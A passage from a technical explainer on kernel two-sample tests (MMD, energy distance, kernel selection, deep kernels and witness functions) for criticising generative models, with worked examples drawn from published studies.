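where x′ is a second independent draw from the model and y′ a second independent draw from the data distribution. The formula adds the average similarity within each distribution and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. If the distributions are equal, all three averages are the same and the MMD is zero. Lloyd and Ghahramani print a plus sign before the term 2 E k(x, y), which is a misprint. Their formula for samples has the correct minus.

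Step 3 gives the best function directly, so the computer does not have to try functions one by one. It is called the witness function and is positive where the model produces too many samples and negative where it produces too few.

### Estimating the MMD and finding a threshold

With m model samples and n data points, the simplest estimate replaces each average with a sample average:

MMD²_b = (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

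This estimate is biased upwards because it counts each point's similarity to itself. When the two distributions are equal, it averages (1/m + 1/n)(E k(x, x) − E k(x, x′)) instead of zero. The unbiased estimate leaves out the self-comparisons:

MMD²_u = Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) / (m(m − 1)) + Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) / (n(n − 1)) − (2/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ),

where the first two sums run over pairs with i ≠ j. It is correct on average but can be negative. Both estimates compare every point with every other, so the cost grows with the square of the number of points. With 10,000 points on each side, the table of similarities has 400 million entries.

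Gretton and colleagues derived a threshold that is valid for any distribution but very conservative. With 100 points in each sample and a Gaussian kernel, the test rejects at the 5% level only if the biased MMD² exceeds about 0.24. When both samples come from a standard normal distribution and the kernel bandwidth is σ = 1, the biased MMD² averages only about 0.008. They also showed that, under the null hypothesis, the unbiased estimate's large-sample distribution is an infinite weighted sum of chi-squared variables, with weights that depend on the unknown distribution of the data.

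Most users therefore run a permutation test, which needs only one table of similarities. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) gives a compact form of the calculation:

1. Pool all the points as z₁, z₂, … and compute the matrix K with entries Kᵢⱼ = k(zᵢ, zⱼ).
2. Make a list of weights ℓ, with 1/m for each model sample and −1/n for each data point. The biased MMD² is Σᵢ Σⱼ ℓᵢ ℓⱼ Kᵢⱼ.
3. For each relabelling, shuffle the weights and compute the sum again. The matrix stays the same. The p-value follows as before, with the original labelling counted among the relabellings.

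Permutation once had a reputation for being slow. *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (Sutherland, Tung and colleagues, 2016) traced this to early code that copied the whole matrix for every relabelling. With 2,000 points in each sample and 200 relabellings, their version took 12 seconds on one processor thread. Estimating the chi-squared weights took 87 seconds with one open-source package and 381 with the original reference code. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) also recommends permutation as usually faster and more effective. It adds that permutation can give valid thresholds for small samples, while estimated weights are reliable only for large ones.

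### An example with four points

Suppose the model produces the values 0 and 1, the held-out data are 0 and 3, and the kernel is exp(−(x − y)²/2). The matrix of similarities is:

| | Model: 0 | Model: 1 | Data: 0 | Data: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model: 0 | 1 | 0.607 | 1 | 0.011 |
| Model: 1 | 0.607 | 1 | 0.607 | 0.135 |
| Data: 0 | 1 | 0.607 | 1 | 0.011 |
| Data: 3 | 0.011 | 0.135 | 0.011 | 1 |

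The average similarity is (1 + 0.607 + 0.607 + 1)/4 = 0.803 within the model samples and (1 + 0.011 + 0.011 + 1)/4 = 0.506 within the data. The average similarity between the two sets is (1 + 0.011 + 0.607 + 0.135)/4 = 0.438. The biased MMD² is therefore 0.803 + 0.506 − 2 × 0.438, or about 0.43, and the MMD is its square root, about 0.66.

The bumps at 0 cancel, so the witness function is proportional to k(1, t) − k(3, t), with a hill at 1 and a valley at 3. It gives a much larger difference in averages than an arbitrary choice from the family. For example, a single bump at 0, which also has size 1, gives a difference of only 0.30. The unbiased estimate is 0.607 + 0.011 − 2 × 0.438, or about −0.26.

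The value 0.43 means little by itself, because multiplying the kernel by ten would turn it into 4.3 without changing the evidence. The critic therefore needs the permutation test. There are six ways to label two of the four points "model". Four of these labelings put one zero in each group and give 0.43, and the other two put both zeros in the same group and give 0.95. All six values are at least as large as the observed one, so the p-value is 1. The unbiased estimate gives the same p-value, as it always does when the two samples are the same size and every point has the same similarity to itself.

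No other four values could have given strong evidence either. Swapping the labels "model" and "data" leaves the MMD unchanged, so at least two of the six relabellings match the observed value, and the p-value cannot fall below 2/6, or about 0.33, however far the data are from the model samples. With three points on each side, the minimum is 2/20 = 0.10. The critic needs at least four on each side, as in the sentence-length example, to reject at the 5% level.

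### What a characteristic kernel guarantees

A kernel is characteristic if different distributions always have different average bump functions μ, so that the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, and so is the Laplace kernel, which replaces the squared distance with a plain distance. A polynomial kernel of degree two is not, because it captures only means, variances and correlations. With a characteristic kernel, the power of the MMD test against any fixed difference tends to one as both samples grow.

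The guarantee puts no limit on how large the samples may need to be. Suppose the data have a standard normal density, and the model multiplies this density by 1 + sin(ωx), adding a ripple. A slow ripple (ω = 1) puts about 29% of the probability in the wrong place, and a fast one (ω = 5) about 32%. Despite these similar errors, with a Gaussian kernel and σ = 1, the true MMD² is 0.10 for the slow ripple and 0.00007 for the fast one. A hundred points on each side are enough to detect the slow ripple but too few to detect the fast one, whose MMD² is far below the 0.008 or so that chance alone produces at this sample size. Another characteristic kernel, such as a Gaussian with a smaller σ, would give a larger MMD² for the fast ripple.

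At any given sample size, there are some differences that no test can reliably detect, as with the model that replays a million stored images. Gretton and colleagues prove this using a model that stores m² real points and draws from them at random. If m is 100, the model stores 10,000 points, and about 61% of samples of 100 contain no repeats. A sample without repeats has the same distribution as 100 fresh real points, so no statistic could distinguish the two. The model's distribution still differs from the data's because the model can never produce a new point, so the MMD between them is positive under a characteristic kernel.

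### The energy distance

Statisticians had developed a similar test from distances. The energy distance between two distributions is

D = 2 E‖x − y‖ − E‖x − x′‖ − E‖y − y′‖,

which is large when points from different distributions lie further apart than points from the same one. Distance measures dissimilarity, so the signs are the reverse of those in the MMD formula.

Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2013), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, showed that the two constructions are the same. They take the kernel

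k(x, y) = ½(‖x‖ + ‖y‖ − ‖x − y‖)

and substitute it into the formula for MMD². The terms ‖x‖ and ‖y‖ cancel, leaving E‖x − y‖ − ½E‖x − x′‖ − ½E‖y − y′‖, so D = 2 MMD². For the four points above, the average distance is 1.5 between the samples, 0.5 within the model samples and 1.5 within the data (counting each point's zero distance to itself). The sample version of D is therefore 3 − 0.5 − 1.5 = 1, and MMD² with this kernel is 0.5.

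The energy distance has no bandwidth to set, but the critic still chooses a kernel when she chooses a distance. Sejdinovic and colleagues point out that raising the distance to any power between 0 and 2 also gives a valid test, and that some powers detect particular differences better than the plain distance. At a power of exactly 2, the statistic compares only the means. The plain distance requires both distributions to have finite means, so the guarantee does not cover the Cauchy data from the predictive checks.

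Stone (2026) released *PTED*, a Python package that runs a permutation test on the energy distance, and compared it with several alternatives, including MMD with a Gaussian kernel. One set of experiments used samples of 2,048 handwritten digits from the MNIST data set and altered one sample by adding noise, removing zeros or blending pairs of digits. PTED detected all three changes, each at nearly the same severity as MMD did. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, applied to a single projection of the images, never detected the noise. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a common score for image generators, did not respond to the missing zeros.

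PTED also rejects when the two samples are too similar. In one experiment, Stone replaced the trained model with a set of narrow normal distributions, one centered on each of 256 training points. As the distributions narrowed and the samples became nearly identical to those points, PTED rejected. The usual one-sided MMD test did not, though Stone notes that a two-sided version would have.

Neither test rejected a much wider version of that model, even though the misfit was obvious in a plot. No test in the comparison, including these two, detected a single outlier among 100 points, however far away it was. Such a point could come from a rare cluster that the other sample happened to miss. These results support using the energy distance as a default that needs no tuning, but they are weaker evidence about real generators, whose errors may be subtler than added noise or a missing digit.

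### Cheaper versions and the power they give up

Gretton and colleagues proposed a version of the test whose computation time grows in proportion to the number of points. It pairs each model sample with a data point, compares each pair with just one other, and averages the results. According to Sutherland and colleagues, this version often needs m² points to match the power of the full test with m. Matching the full test on 1,000 held-out images would then take a million images and save no computation. The method suits plentiful streaming data better than a small held-out set. Dividing the data into blocks and averaging the MMD² across them is a compromise between this method and the full test.

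The test in *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Chatterjee and Ramdas, 2025) keeps all the comparisons but needs no relabellings. It pairs each model sample xᵢ with a data point yᵢ and goes through the pairs in order. For each pair, it estimates the witness function from the earlier pairs only and records the function's value at xᵢ minus its value at yᵢ. If the distributions are equal, the expected difference is zero whatever the earlier pairs were. The sum of the differences, divided by an estimate of its standard deviation, then follows a standard normal distribution in large samples, so the critic rejects at the 5% level when this ratio exceeds 1.645.

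Computation time still grows with the square of the sample size, but the calculation runs once instead of hundreds of times. In simulations with normal data in 10 to 100 dimensions, the martingale test had slightly less power than the full test and more than the linear and block versions. This fits the theory, which shows that when the distributions differ, the martingale estimate has 5/4 the variance of the full estimate and so needs about 25% more data to match its precision. The result also depends on the order of the points, so the critic should fix a random order before she looks at the result.

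Other methods speed up the statistic itself by approximating the kernel. Chatalic, Letizia and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Nyström-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations*, compare every point with a small set of landmark points instead of with every other point. Choi and Kim (2024), in *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features*, study replacing the kernel with an average of randomly chosen waves. If the number of waves stays fixed, the test loses the guarantee of a characteristic kernel, and for infinitely many pairs of different distributions its power stays close to the significance level however much data the critic collects. Letting the number of waves grow with the sample size, even very slowly, restores the guarantee.

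Under suitable conditions, and with enough landmarks or waves, both methods can use less than quadratic computation and still detect differences that shrink as fast with sample size as those the full test detects. These results concern rates, so either method can still have less power than the full test at a particular sample size. The loss may be small in practice. Stone used landmarks with the energy distance on 8,192 points and found that 512 landmarks made the test nearly ten times faster, with almost no loss of power at detecting noise in digits.

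Faster versions of the MMD test save little time on small samples. *Kernel Two-Sample Testing via Directional Components Analysis* (2025) reports that a truncated version of the MMD ran 14.6 times faster than the permutation test with 100 points on each side, but the permutation test took only 0.05 seconds. Stone's MMD test on 2,048 digits per side, with 512 relabellings, took 0.4 seconds on a graphics processor. A critic with a few thousand held-out points can usually run the full test quickly and has no reason to give up statistical power for speed.

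## Choosing the kernel so that the test can detect the difference

With a characteristic kernel, the MMD test will detect any difference if the samples are large enough. A critic has only a fixed number of held-out points, though, and at that sample size her choice of kernel determines which differences she can find. Two extreme bandwidths of the Gaussian kernel show why. If σ is far smaller than the gaps between points, every similarity between two different points is close to zero, so the unbiased estimate is close to zero for every labelling. If σ is far larger than the whole data set, k(x, y) is close to 1 − ‖x − y‖²/2σ². Substituting this into the formula for MMD² cancels everything except the difference in means:

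MMD² ≈ ‖E x − E y‖² / σ².

With a very large bandwidth, then, the test does little more than compare means.

### The median heuristic and the Blobs problem

Most people set σ by the median heuristic, which uses the median distance between pairs of points in the pooled sample. This distance doesn't depend on which points came from the model and which from the data, so the permutation test remains valid. Sutherland and colleagues report that the heuristic often works well and cite work that justifies it when the two distributions have different means. It fails when the distributions differ on a much smaller scale than the overall spread of the data.

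The standard example of this failure is the Blobs problem. In Sutherland and colleagues' version, each distribution is a 5 by 5 grid of two-dimensional normal distributions with centres 10 units apart. In one distribution, every blob is round, with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. In the other, the two coordinates are correlated within each blob, which stretches it along a diagonal. The parameter ε is the ratio of a blob's variance along its long axis to that along its short axis. The blob centres and the variance of each coordinate are the same in both distributions.

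Most pairs of points come from different blobs, so the median distance is about 24. At a bandwidth of 24, two points 2 units apart have a similarity of 0.997, and the shape of a blob hardly affects the result. For ε = 6, the true MMD² is about 0.0000003. With 500 points in each sample, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.0013, thousands of times larger. At a bandwidth of 1, the true MMD² is about 0.0010 and the standard deviation about 0.0005, so the test has a reasonable chance of detecting the difference.

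Sutherland and colleagues drew 500 points from each distribution, tried 30 bandwidths and repeated the experiment 100 times for each of several values of ε. The median heuristic chose too large a bandwidth every time. In *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026), English, Fukumizu and Suzuki measured the consequence on a similar problem with nine blobs. With 360 points in each sample, the median heuristic gave a power of 5.5%, about the same as the 5% rate of false rejections.

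### Why the best kernel does not simply have the largest MMD

To choose a better kernel, the critic needs to know how the kernel affects power. Let m be the number of points in each sample. When the two distributions differ, the unbiased estimate is approximately normal in large samples. Its mean is the true MMD² and its standard deviation is about s/√m, where s depends on the kernel and the distributions. When the distributions are equal, the estimate shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/m, so the threshold for rejection has the form c/m. The power is the probability that the estimate exceeds this threshold:

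power ≈ Φ( (MMD² − c/m) / (s/√m) ) = Φ( √m × MMD²/s − c/(√m × s) ).

As m grows, the first term inside the last bracket grows and the second shrinks. For large samples, the test is therefore most powerful with the kernel that maximizes MMD²/s.

Choosing the kernel that maximises MMD² ignores the noise in the estimate, so it can give a less powerful test. In an invented example, one kernel has a true MMD² of 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.02 for the estimate and a test threshold of 0.03. A second kernel has a true MMD² of 0.01, a standard deviation of 0.003 and a threshold of 0.005. The first kernel has twice the MMD², but its power is only Φ(−0.5), or 31%, compared with Φ(1.67), or 95%, for the second.

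In the Blobs experiment, choosing the bandwidth with the largest estimated MMD² often gave a test with low power, because the estimates at low-power bandwidths were so noisy that one of them could be the largest by luck. Choosing the bandwidth with the largest estimated ratio never gave a test with low power, and its power was close to the best available. Sutherland and colleagues also used the ratio to choose a kernel for criticising a GAN's images of handwritten digits.

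When samples are small relative to the difference, the ratio is not enough because the term containing the threshold matters too. Sutherland and colleagues recommend maximising the whole expression in that case. The critic also has to estimate s. *Unbiased estimators for the variance of MMD estimators* (Sutherland, 2019) corrects a bias in the group's original formula with almost no extra computation.

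### Why the critic splits the data, and what it costs

A critic who chooses the kernel and runs the test on the same points will reject the null hypothesis too often. Among many kernels, some will separate the two samples by chance, and her search favours those. An ordinary permutation test does not correct for this because it reuses the kernel chosen for the real labelling on every relabelling. Repeating the search for every relabelling would make the comparison fair, but if the kernel uses a neural network, she would have to train hundreds of networks.

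The usual solution is to split both samples, choose the kernel on one part and run the permutation test on the other. The chosen kernel is then independent of the test points, so the p-value is valid even if the kernel is poor. Splitting can reduce power because it leaves fewer points for the test. It can also leave too few points for choosing the kernel, and *Meta Two-Sample Testing* (2021) notes that the kernel then overfits.

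English and colleagues measured how much power is lost by splitting the data on their nine blobs. With 360 points in each sample, they chose a Gaussian bandwidth on half the points and tested on the other half, which gave a power of 55.7%. Choosing the bandwidth on another 360 points per sample and testing on all the original ones raised the power to 96.2%. In model criticism, held-out data is the scarce sample, because the critic can usually generate more samples from the model.

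Most experiments split the data in half between training the kernel and running the test. In theory, the share used for training can shrink as the dataset grows. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, derived a bound on power that is highest when the number of training points grows only slightly faster than N^(3/4), where N is the total number of points. This result assumes that training finds the best kernel for the training points.

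*Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting* (2020) uses all the data both to learn a combination of kernels and to run the test, and corrects the statistic's distribution under the null hypothesis to account for the learning. This method works for a limited set of kernels that the critic fixes in advance, whereas splitting the data works for any kernel she can train.

### Deep kernels

A Gaussian kernel treats every region of the data alike, so even the best bandwidth can be a poor compromise. Liu and colleagues used a version of Blobs in which the blobs of one distribution have different shapes, with some stretched along one diagonal and some along the other. No single bandwidth suits them all. Their deep kernel adapts to each region by using a neural network φ that turns each point into a vector of features:

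k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] q(x, y).

Here κ is a Gaussian kernel on the features, q is a Gaussian kernel on the original points, and ε is a number between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the shape of the blobs). If the network gives two very different images the same features, the factor q prevents the kernel from treating them as nearly identical. The term ε × q(x, y) keeps the kernel characteristic however badly training goes.

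Training works as follows:

1. Take a batch of points from the training part of each sample, and compute the estimated MMD² and its standard deviation with the current kernel.
2. Adjust the network's weights, ε and the bandwidths of κ and q to increase the ratio of MMD² to its standard deviation.
3. Repeat with new batches, then fix the kernel and run a permutation test on the remaining points.

Liu and colleagues compared real handwritten digits with digits from an early image GAN. With 400 images of each kind, the deep kernel had a power of 99.6%, while a single Gaussian with an optimised bandwidth had 36.3%. They also compared the CIFAR-10 test set with CIFAR-10.1, a set of photographs other researchers collected to replicate it. The deep kernel detected a difference 74.4% of the time and the Gaussian 31.6%. On four measurements from particle collisions, the deep kernel was only slightly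 better, at 40.3% against 37.6% with 3,000 points. The deep kernel helped most on images, where distances between raw pixels measure similarity poorly.

Part of the gain came from the training objective. When Liu and colleagues trained the same kind of deep kernel to maximise MMD² alone, its average power over four problems fell from 76.1% to 64.6%.

They also proved that, under certain conditions, the chosen kernel converges to the best one in its family as the training sample grows. Their bound on the error shrinks with the cube root of the sample size and grows with roughly the square root of the number of parameters. For a network with hundreds of thousands of parameters and a thousand training images, the bound is too loose to be useful.

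Carrell, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Rank Thinning*, gave the first power guarantees for deep kernels that hold at finite sample sizes. They apply to a fast test called Compress Then Test, which divides the samples into bins and keeps a few representative points from each. It chooses these points so that their average similarities stay close to those of the full bin, and it then permutes whole bins instead of single points. For any power the critic wants, there is a constant C such that the test reaches it whenever

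MMD ≥ C (1 + R/2^g) / √m,

where m is the size of the smaller sample, g controls how many representatives the test keeps, and R measures the loss from compression. The full MMD test has the same guarantee without the term R/2^g. If the points and their features have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, R grows only as a power of the logarithm of the sample size. The critic can therefore keep enough representatives to offset it while the computation time grows almost in proportion to the number of points.

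In an experiment with 16,384 simulated particle collisions in each sample, Compress Then Test matched the power of the full deep-kernel test in a fraction of the time. The theory guarantees much less than this. With two measurements and 20 learned features, it allows R to grow as the logarithm to the power 12.5, while Carrell and colleagues found growth of about the fifth power in practice. The guarantee also takes the trained network as given, and it does not apply if training produces a kernel under which the MMD between the two distributions is too small to meet its condition.

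### Combining many kernels without splitting

The critic can use several bandwidths at once instead of choosing one, and keep all her data for the test. She then has to control the false rejections that come from trying several statistics.

*Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) describes MMDAgg, a method by Schrab and colleagues that runs a test for each kernel and rejects if any test statistic exceeds its threshold. The thresholds are stricter than in a single test. MMDAgg sets them together by simulating the null hypothesis, for example by relabelling the points, so that at least one statistic exceeds its threshold in at most 5% of the simulations. Testing ten kernels separately at 0.5% each would also keep false rejections to 5%, but kernels with neighbouring bandwidths tend to reject on the same data sets, so setting the thresholds together allows a less strict threshold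 for each kernel.

MMD-FUSE, by Biggs and colleagues, merges the kernels into one statistic. Let Tₖ be the estimated MMD² for kernel k, divided by a factor that puts the different kernels on a common scale. The statistic is

(1/λ) log( average over k of exp(λ Tₖ) ),

which is a soft maximum. If three kernels give the values 0, 0 and 3, their average is 1 and their maximum is 3. The statistic is 2.0 when λ = 1 and 2.9 when λ = 10. One kernel that detects a strong difference can thus raise the result even if the others detect nothing. *Classical and quantum kernel fusion for two-sample testing* (2025) explains why a plain maximum of the unscaled estimates works less well. It rises as the critic adds kernels, relevant or not, and the size and variance of the MMD depend on the bandwidth. The computer recalculates the whole statistic for every relabelling, so the permutation test remains valid.

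With 360 points per sample from the nine blobs, English and colleagues found that MMDAgg had a power of 93.5% and MMD-FUSE 93.1%. Both were close to the 96.2% of a single Gaussian kernel whose bandwidth the researchers had chosen with extra data. With 270 points, both had a power of about 76%, compared with 39% when half the data was used to choose a bandwidth.

The same paper compares 200 images of all ten digits with 200 images from a set without 4s, 6s or 8s. MMD-FUSE detected the missing digits 62% of the time, MMDAgg 59%, and the test with a Gaussian kernel chosen on half the data only 9%. Some of this gap may come from how the single-kernel tests scaled the images. They divided each pixel by its median difference between images, or by 0.0001 if the median was smaller, which gives enormous weight to pixels that are usually blank.

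*Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* proposes a way to combine kernels that accounts for how their MMD estimates vary together. It reports higher power than MMDAgg for a range of differences between distributions.

### Dropping the noisy directions

A kernel also determines how much weight the test gives to different kinds of difference, and a recent method changes these weights directly. *Kernel Two-Sample Testing via Directional Components Analysis* writes the MMD as a sum of squared differences in averages,

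MMD² = Σ ( E eᵢ(x) − E eᵢ(y) )²,

where e₁, e₂, … are functions that the kernel and the pooled distribution define together. The leading functions describe the broadest patterns of similarity among the points, and a moderate sample is enough to estimate them well. Later functions usually describe finer patterns, and their estimates are noisier. The full MMD test includes them all. The directional test keeps only the leading ones, which removes noise from the statistic and makes the result less sensitive to small changes in the bandwidth.

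The test cannot detect a difference confined to the discarded functions. In the Blobs problem with a bandwidth of 24, the leading functions vary slowly across the whole grid and capture little of any single blob's shape, so dropping the rest would not help. The method can improve a reasonable kernel, but the critic still needs a bandwidth near the scale of the difference.

### When to learn a kernel and when to combine several

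Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests*, compared the two approaches by testing real CIFAR-10 images against CIFAR-10.1 and against the output of four image generators. The generator tests used 1,000 images from each source. The deep kernel used half its images for training, while MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE used all of them for testing. The table gives power at the 5% level.

| Compared with CIFAR-10 | Deep kernel | MMDAgg | MMD-FUSE |
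|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 83% | 86% | 94% |
| ScoreSDE (diffusion model) | 9% | 15% | 17% |
| Rectified flow | 8% | 15% | 27% |
| MeanFlow (one-step generator) | 28% | 75% | 79% |
| StyleGAN-XL (GAN) | 15% | 22% | 18% |

The combined kernels did better in every row, although some of the gaps are within the experiment's margin of error. All three tests missed most of the differences between real images and those from the diffusion model, the rectified flow and the GAN. The deep kernel had needed only 400 images to tell the early GAN's digits from real ones almost every time, but the errors of these newer generators are much subtler.

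Training on half the data can still give a more powerful test. Wang and colleagues' own test also splits the sample, but it trains a network like those in flow-based generators, which learn how to move points from one distribution to another. Its power was 32% to 40% on the three generators that the kernel tests mostly missed, well above both combined tests. On MeanFlow its power was 60%, lower than both. So where a deep kernel does worse in the table, what its network learned didn't make up for the images used to train it.

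Combining kernels is the better default for a critic with a few hundred or a thousand held-out points, especially when she suspects a difference in scale, as in the Blobs problem. One of a range of bandwidths is likely to suit such a difference, and she doesn't have to set aside data for training. Learning a kernel makes more sense when half of her held-out data is enough for the test, or when the difference depends on structure that no standard kernel captures, such as the shape of an object in a photograph. She should choose between the two before seeing the results. If she runs both and reports the smaller p-value, she has to correct for running two tests, for instance by running each at the 2.5% level.

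## The witness function: finding where model and data differ

A rejection shows that the model is wrong but not what to fix. The witness function helps by giving every possible data point a number that shows whether the model produces too many or too few samples near it. It takes little extra computation because the MMD test already computes the similarities it needs.

### A difference between two density estimates

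With m model samples x₁, x₂, … and n held-out points y₁, y₂, …, the empirical witness function is

f(t) = (1/m) Σ k(xᵢ, t) − (1/n) Σ k(yⱼ, t).

Each sum places a bump on every point of one sample and averages the bumps. With a Gaussian kernel, this average is a kernel density estimate, a smooth alternative to a histogram, apart from a constant that would make the area under the curve equal to 1. Both sums need the same constant. As Lloyd and Ghahramani point out, the witness function is therefore the difference between an estimate of the model's density and an estimate of the data's. This is why a positive value means too many model samples and a negative value too few. (This version is not rescaled to size 1, which changes the height of its peaks but not their position.)

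In the earlier example, with model samples 0 and 1 and data points 0 and 3, the witness function is f(t) = ½k(1, t) − ½k(3, t). Its average is 0.365 over the two model samples and −0.067 over the two data points. The difference, 0.43, is the biased MMD² from before. The test statistic is always the average of the witness over the model samples minus its average over the data.

When the outcomes come from a short list, the critic can use a kernel that equals 1 for identical outcomes and 0 otherwise. The witness is then the model's probability for an outcome minus the correct probability. If a language model answers "heads" 70% of the time when asked to flip a fair coin, the witness is 0.2 for heads and −0.2 for tails. *Sample What You Say* (2026) derives a reward for each answer from the witness and uses it to train language models to move their outcomes towards a target distribution.

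To use the witness for criticism, the critic takes these steps:

1. Draw samples from the model and run the MMD test against held-out data. If the test does not reject, the shape of the witness may be nothing but noise.
2. Find the peaks and troughs. In one or two dimensions she can plot the function. In more dimensions a computer can climb to the peaks from many starting points, because the function has a gradient everywhere.
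3. Look at the model samples nearest the peaks, which show what the model overproduces, and the real points nearest the troughs, which show what it neglects.

Instead of climbing, she can also evaluate the witness at every sample and look at those with the highest and lowest values.

### Newcomb's data, with and without the outliers

Lloyd and Ghahramani first tried the method on Newcomb's 66 measurements of the speed of light. They fitted a normal distribution by maximum likelihood, drew 1,000 points from it and ran the test with a Gaussian kernel. They chose the bandwidth by cross-validation, taking the one whose density estimate best predicted held-out points. The p-value was below 0.001. The witness had a trough at the centre of the data and a peak on either side, so the model put too little probability in the middle and too much around it. Lloyd and Ghahramani suggest using a distribution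 with heavier tails or modelling outliers explicitly.

The two low values, −44 and −2, affected this result mainly by doubling the fitted standard deviation. Lloyd and Ghahramani then refitted the normal distribution without them and tested it against all 66 measurements. The p-value rose to about 0.5, although −44 now lay about 14 standard deviations below the model's mean.

The test misses the outliers because each measurement has a weight of only 1/66 in the witness. With a bandwidth of 3 nanoseconds, for example, the two outliers add about 0.0008 to the true MMD², while at these sample sizes the biased estimate averages about 0.010 by chance alone. The comparison also favored the model because it used almost the same measurements that the model was fitted to. A predictive check on the smallest measurement would have rejected the model.

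Lloyd and Ghahramani do not consider this a failure. The Gaussian kernel detects what they call dense discrepancies, which involve a sizeable share of the points, and a test sensitive to too many kinds of discrepancy would have little power. That is a fair defence of the test, but finding a model's rare and extreme errors requires a separate check on the extremes.

### Ten dimensions seen through two

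Density estimates become very noisy in many dimensions, which makes the witness hard to interpret. Lloyd and Ghahramani therefore first reduced the points to two dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), keeping the two directions along which the points vary most.

They generated ten-dimensional data in five clusters, four normal and one from a t-distribution, which has heavier tails. They fitted a mixture of five normal distributions to the data. In a plot of the two components, one cluster looked different from the rest, but it was hard to tell by eye whether the model's samples differed from the data. The MMD test gave a p-value of 0.05, and the witness picked out the badly fitted cluster. Its values ran from about −0.035 to 0.01, so the main feature was a trough, as in Newcomb's data. A mixture of ten normal distributions passed the test because it could approximate the t-distribution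 closely enough for the amount of data available.

PCA depends on the points, so Lloyd and Ghahramani repeated it within every simulation of the null hypothesis to keep the p-value valid. But PCA retains only the two directions with the most variation, so the test can miss an error in the other eight. The result was also only just significant at the 5% level, on a problem whose answer the researchers already knew.

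### Neural networks that draw the wrong digit

Lloyd and Ghahramani next examined restricted Boltzmann machines (RBMs), an early kind of generative network with a single hidden layer. They trained one on the MNIST handwritten digits together with their labels. To generate a digit, they started from a random training image, fixed the label and updated the network 1,000 times. They had to fix the label because the network otherwise strongly favoured certain digits. That bias was already a serious error, but they excluded it from the comparison by comparing each digit separately.

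They drew 3,000 samples, reduced the images to two principal components and ran one test per digit. Every p-value was below 0.001. They then displayed the digits closest to the two most extreme peaks for each label. The samples looked like digits, and it was hard to see a systematic fault in a random selection. Faults were easier to see in the digits at the peaks, where the clearest problem was that a "2" and a "3" looked much alike.

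One badly trained network could have produced this result. To rule that out, Lloyd and Ghahramani trained 1,500 RBMs from different random starting points and took one sample from each. All the p-values were again below 0.001. The peaks included a 0 generated under the label 7 and a 5 generated under the label 8. Because the test ignores isolated points, a peak requires similar samples from many networks, so they concluded that RBMs make these mistakes consistently.

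They also tested a deep belief network, which stacks several such layers. Its p-values were below 0.001 for eight digits, 0.010 for the 7 and 0.150 for the 4. Apart from a strange-looking 1, the peaks no longer showed digits under the wrong label, but the 2, 3, 7 and 8 looked "ghosted", with strokes that faded in and out. The real digits nearest the troughs showed no ghosting. Lloyd and Ghahramani suggest that errors in the network's top layers spread downwards into many pixels, but they did not test this.

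The evidence for these visual descriptions is weaker than the p-values. A digit can lie close to a peak in two principal components but differ from its neighbours in many other ways, so one or two digits per peak may not be typical of what the model overproduces. In the published NeurIPS reviews, one anonymous reviewer found this part hard to follow because the witness can't be plotted for images.

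### Thirteen time series

A regression model predicts an output y for a given input x, such as unemployment at a given date. Lloyd and Ghahramani adapted the test by keeping the real inputs, drawing a new output from the model for each one, and comparing the real pairs (x, y) with the simulated pairs. They simulated further sets of outputs from the model to get the null distribution.

They applied this to four methods, using held-out points from 13 time series. Linear regression fits a straight line. The other three use Gaussian processes, which are distributions over curves. One assumes a smooth curve, one learns repeating patterns through a spectral mixture kernel, and one, called ABCD, automatically builds its model from simpler parts. The table shows the number of series on which the test rejected each method, after a correction that limits the expected share of rejections that are false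 to 5%.

| Method | Series rejected, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 11 |
| Gaussian process, smooth curve | 9 |
| Gaussian process, spectral mixture | 8 |
| ABCD | 4 |

For the smooth-curve model of solar data, the witness function had a narrow trough in a period when the measurements varied unusually little. The model assumed the same amount of noise throughout, so it spread its predictions too widely there. ABCD was the only one of the four methods that allowed the noise to change over time.

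The witness also revealed errors in ABCD's models. In the unemployment series, the witness had peaks and troughs at the same dates, where the data had recurring outliers. ABCD assumes normally distributed noise, so it had fitted the outliers with a large variance at those dates. In an internet traffic series, the data seemed to have a hard lower limit, which a normal distribution cannot reproduce. Both errors would be hard to see in a plot of the fitted curve, because the curve followed the general course of the data well.

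The p-values deserve some caution. Another NeurIPS reviewer doubted that simulating from the fitted model gives the right null distribution, since errors in the fit might change it, and recommended a method designed for dependent data. Lloyd and Ghahramani replied that, as far as they understood it, that method has no equivalent of the witness function and so would not show where the model and data differ.

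### A GAN whose digits people could not tell from real ones

Sutherland and colleagues applied the same idea to a stronger model, a GAN trained on MNIST. Salimans and colleagues, who developed the GAN, had called its digits "completely indistinguishable from dataset images". Online annotators had distinguished the generated digits from real ones only 52.4% of the time, barely better than guessing.

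The raw images contained small pixel-level artefacts that made them trivial for a computer to distinguish. Sutherland and colleagues removed these by turning every pixel black or white, which hardly changed how the digits looked. They then compared three kernels:

- A Gaussian kernel with a learned weight for each pixel. They trained the weights on 2,000 samples to maximise the ratio of MMD² to its standard deviation.
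- A Gaussian kernel on the unweighted pixels, with its bandwidth chosen to maximise the same ratio.
- A Gaussian kernel with the median heuristic, which gave a bandwidth five times larger.

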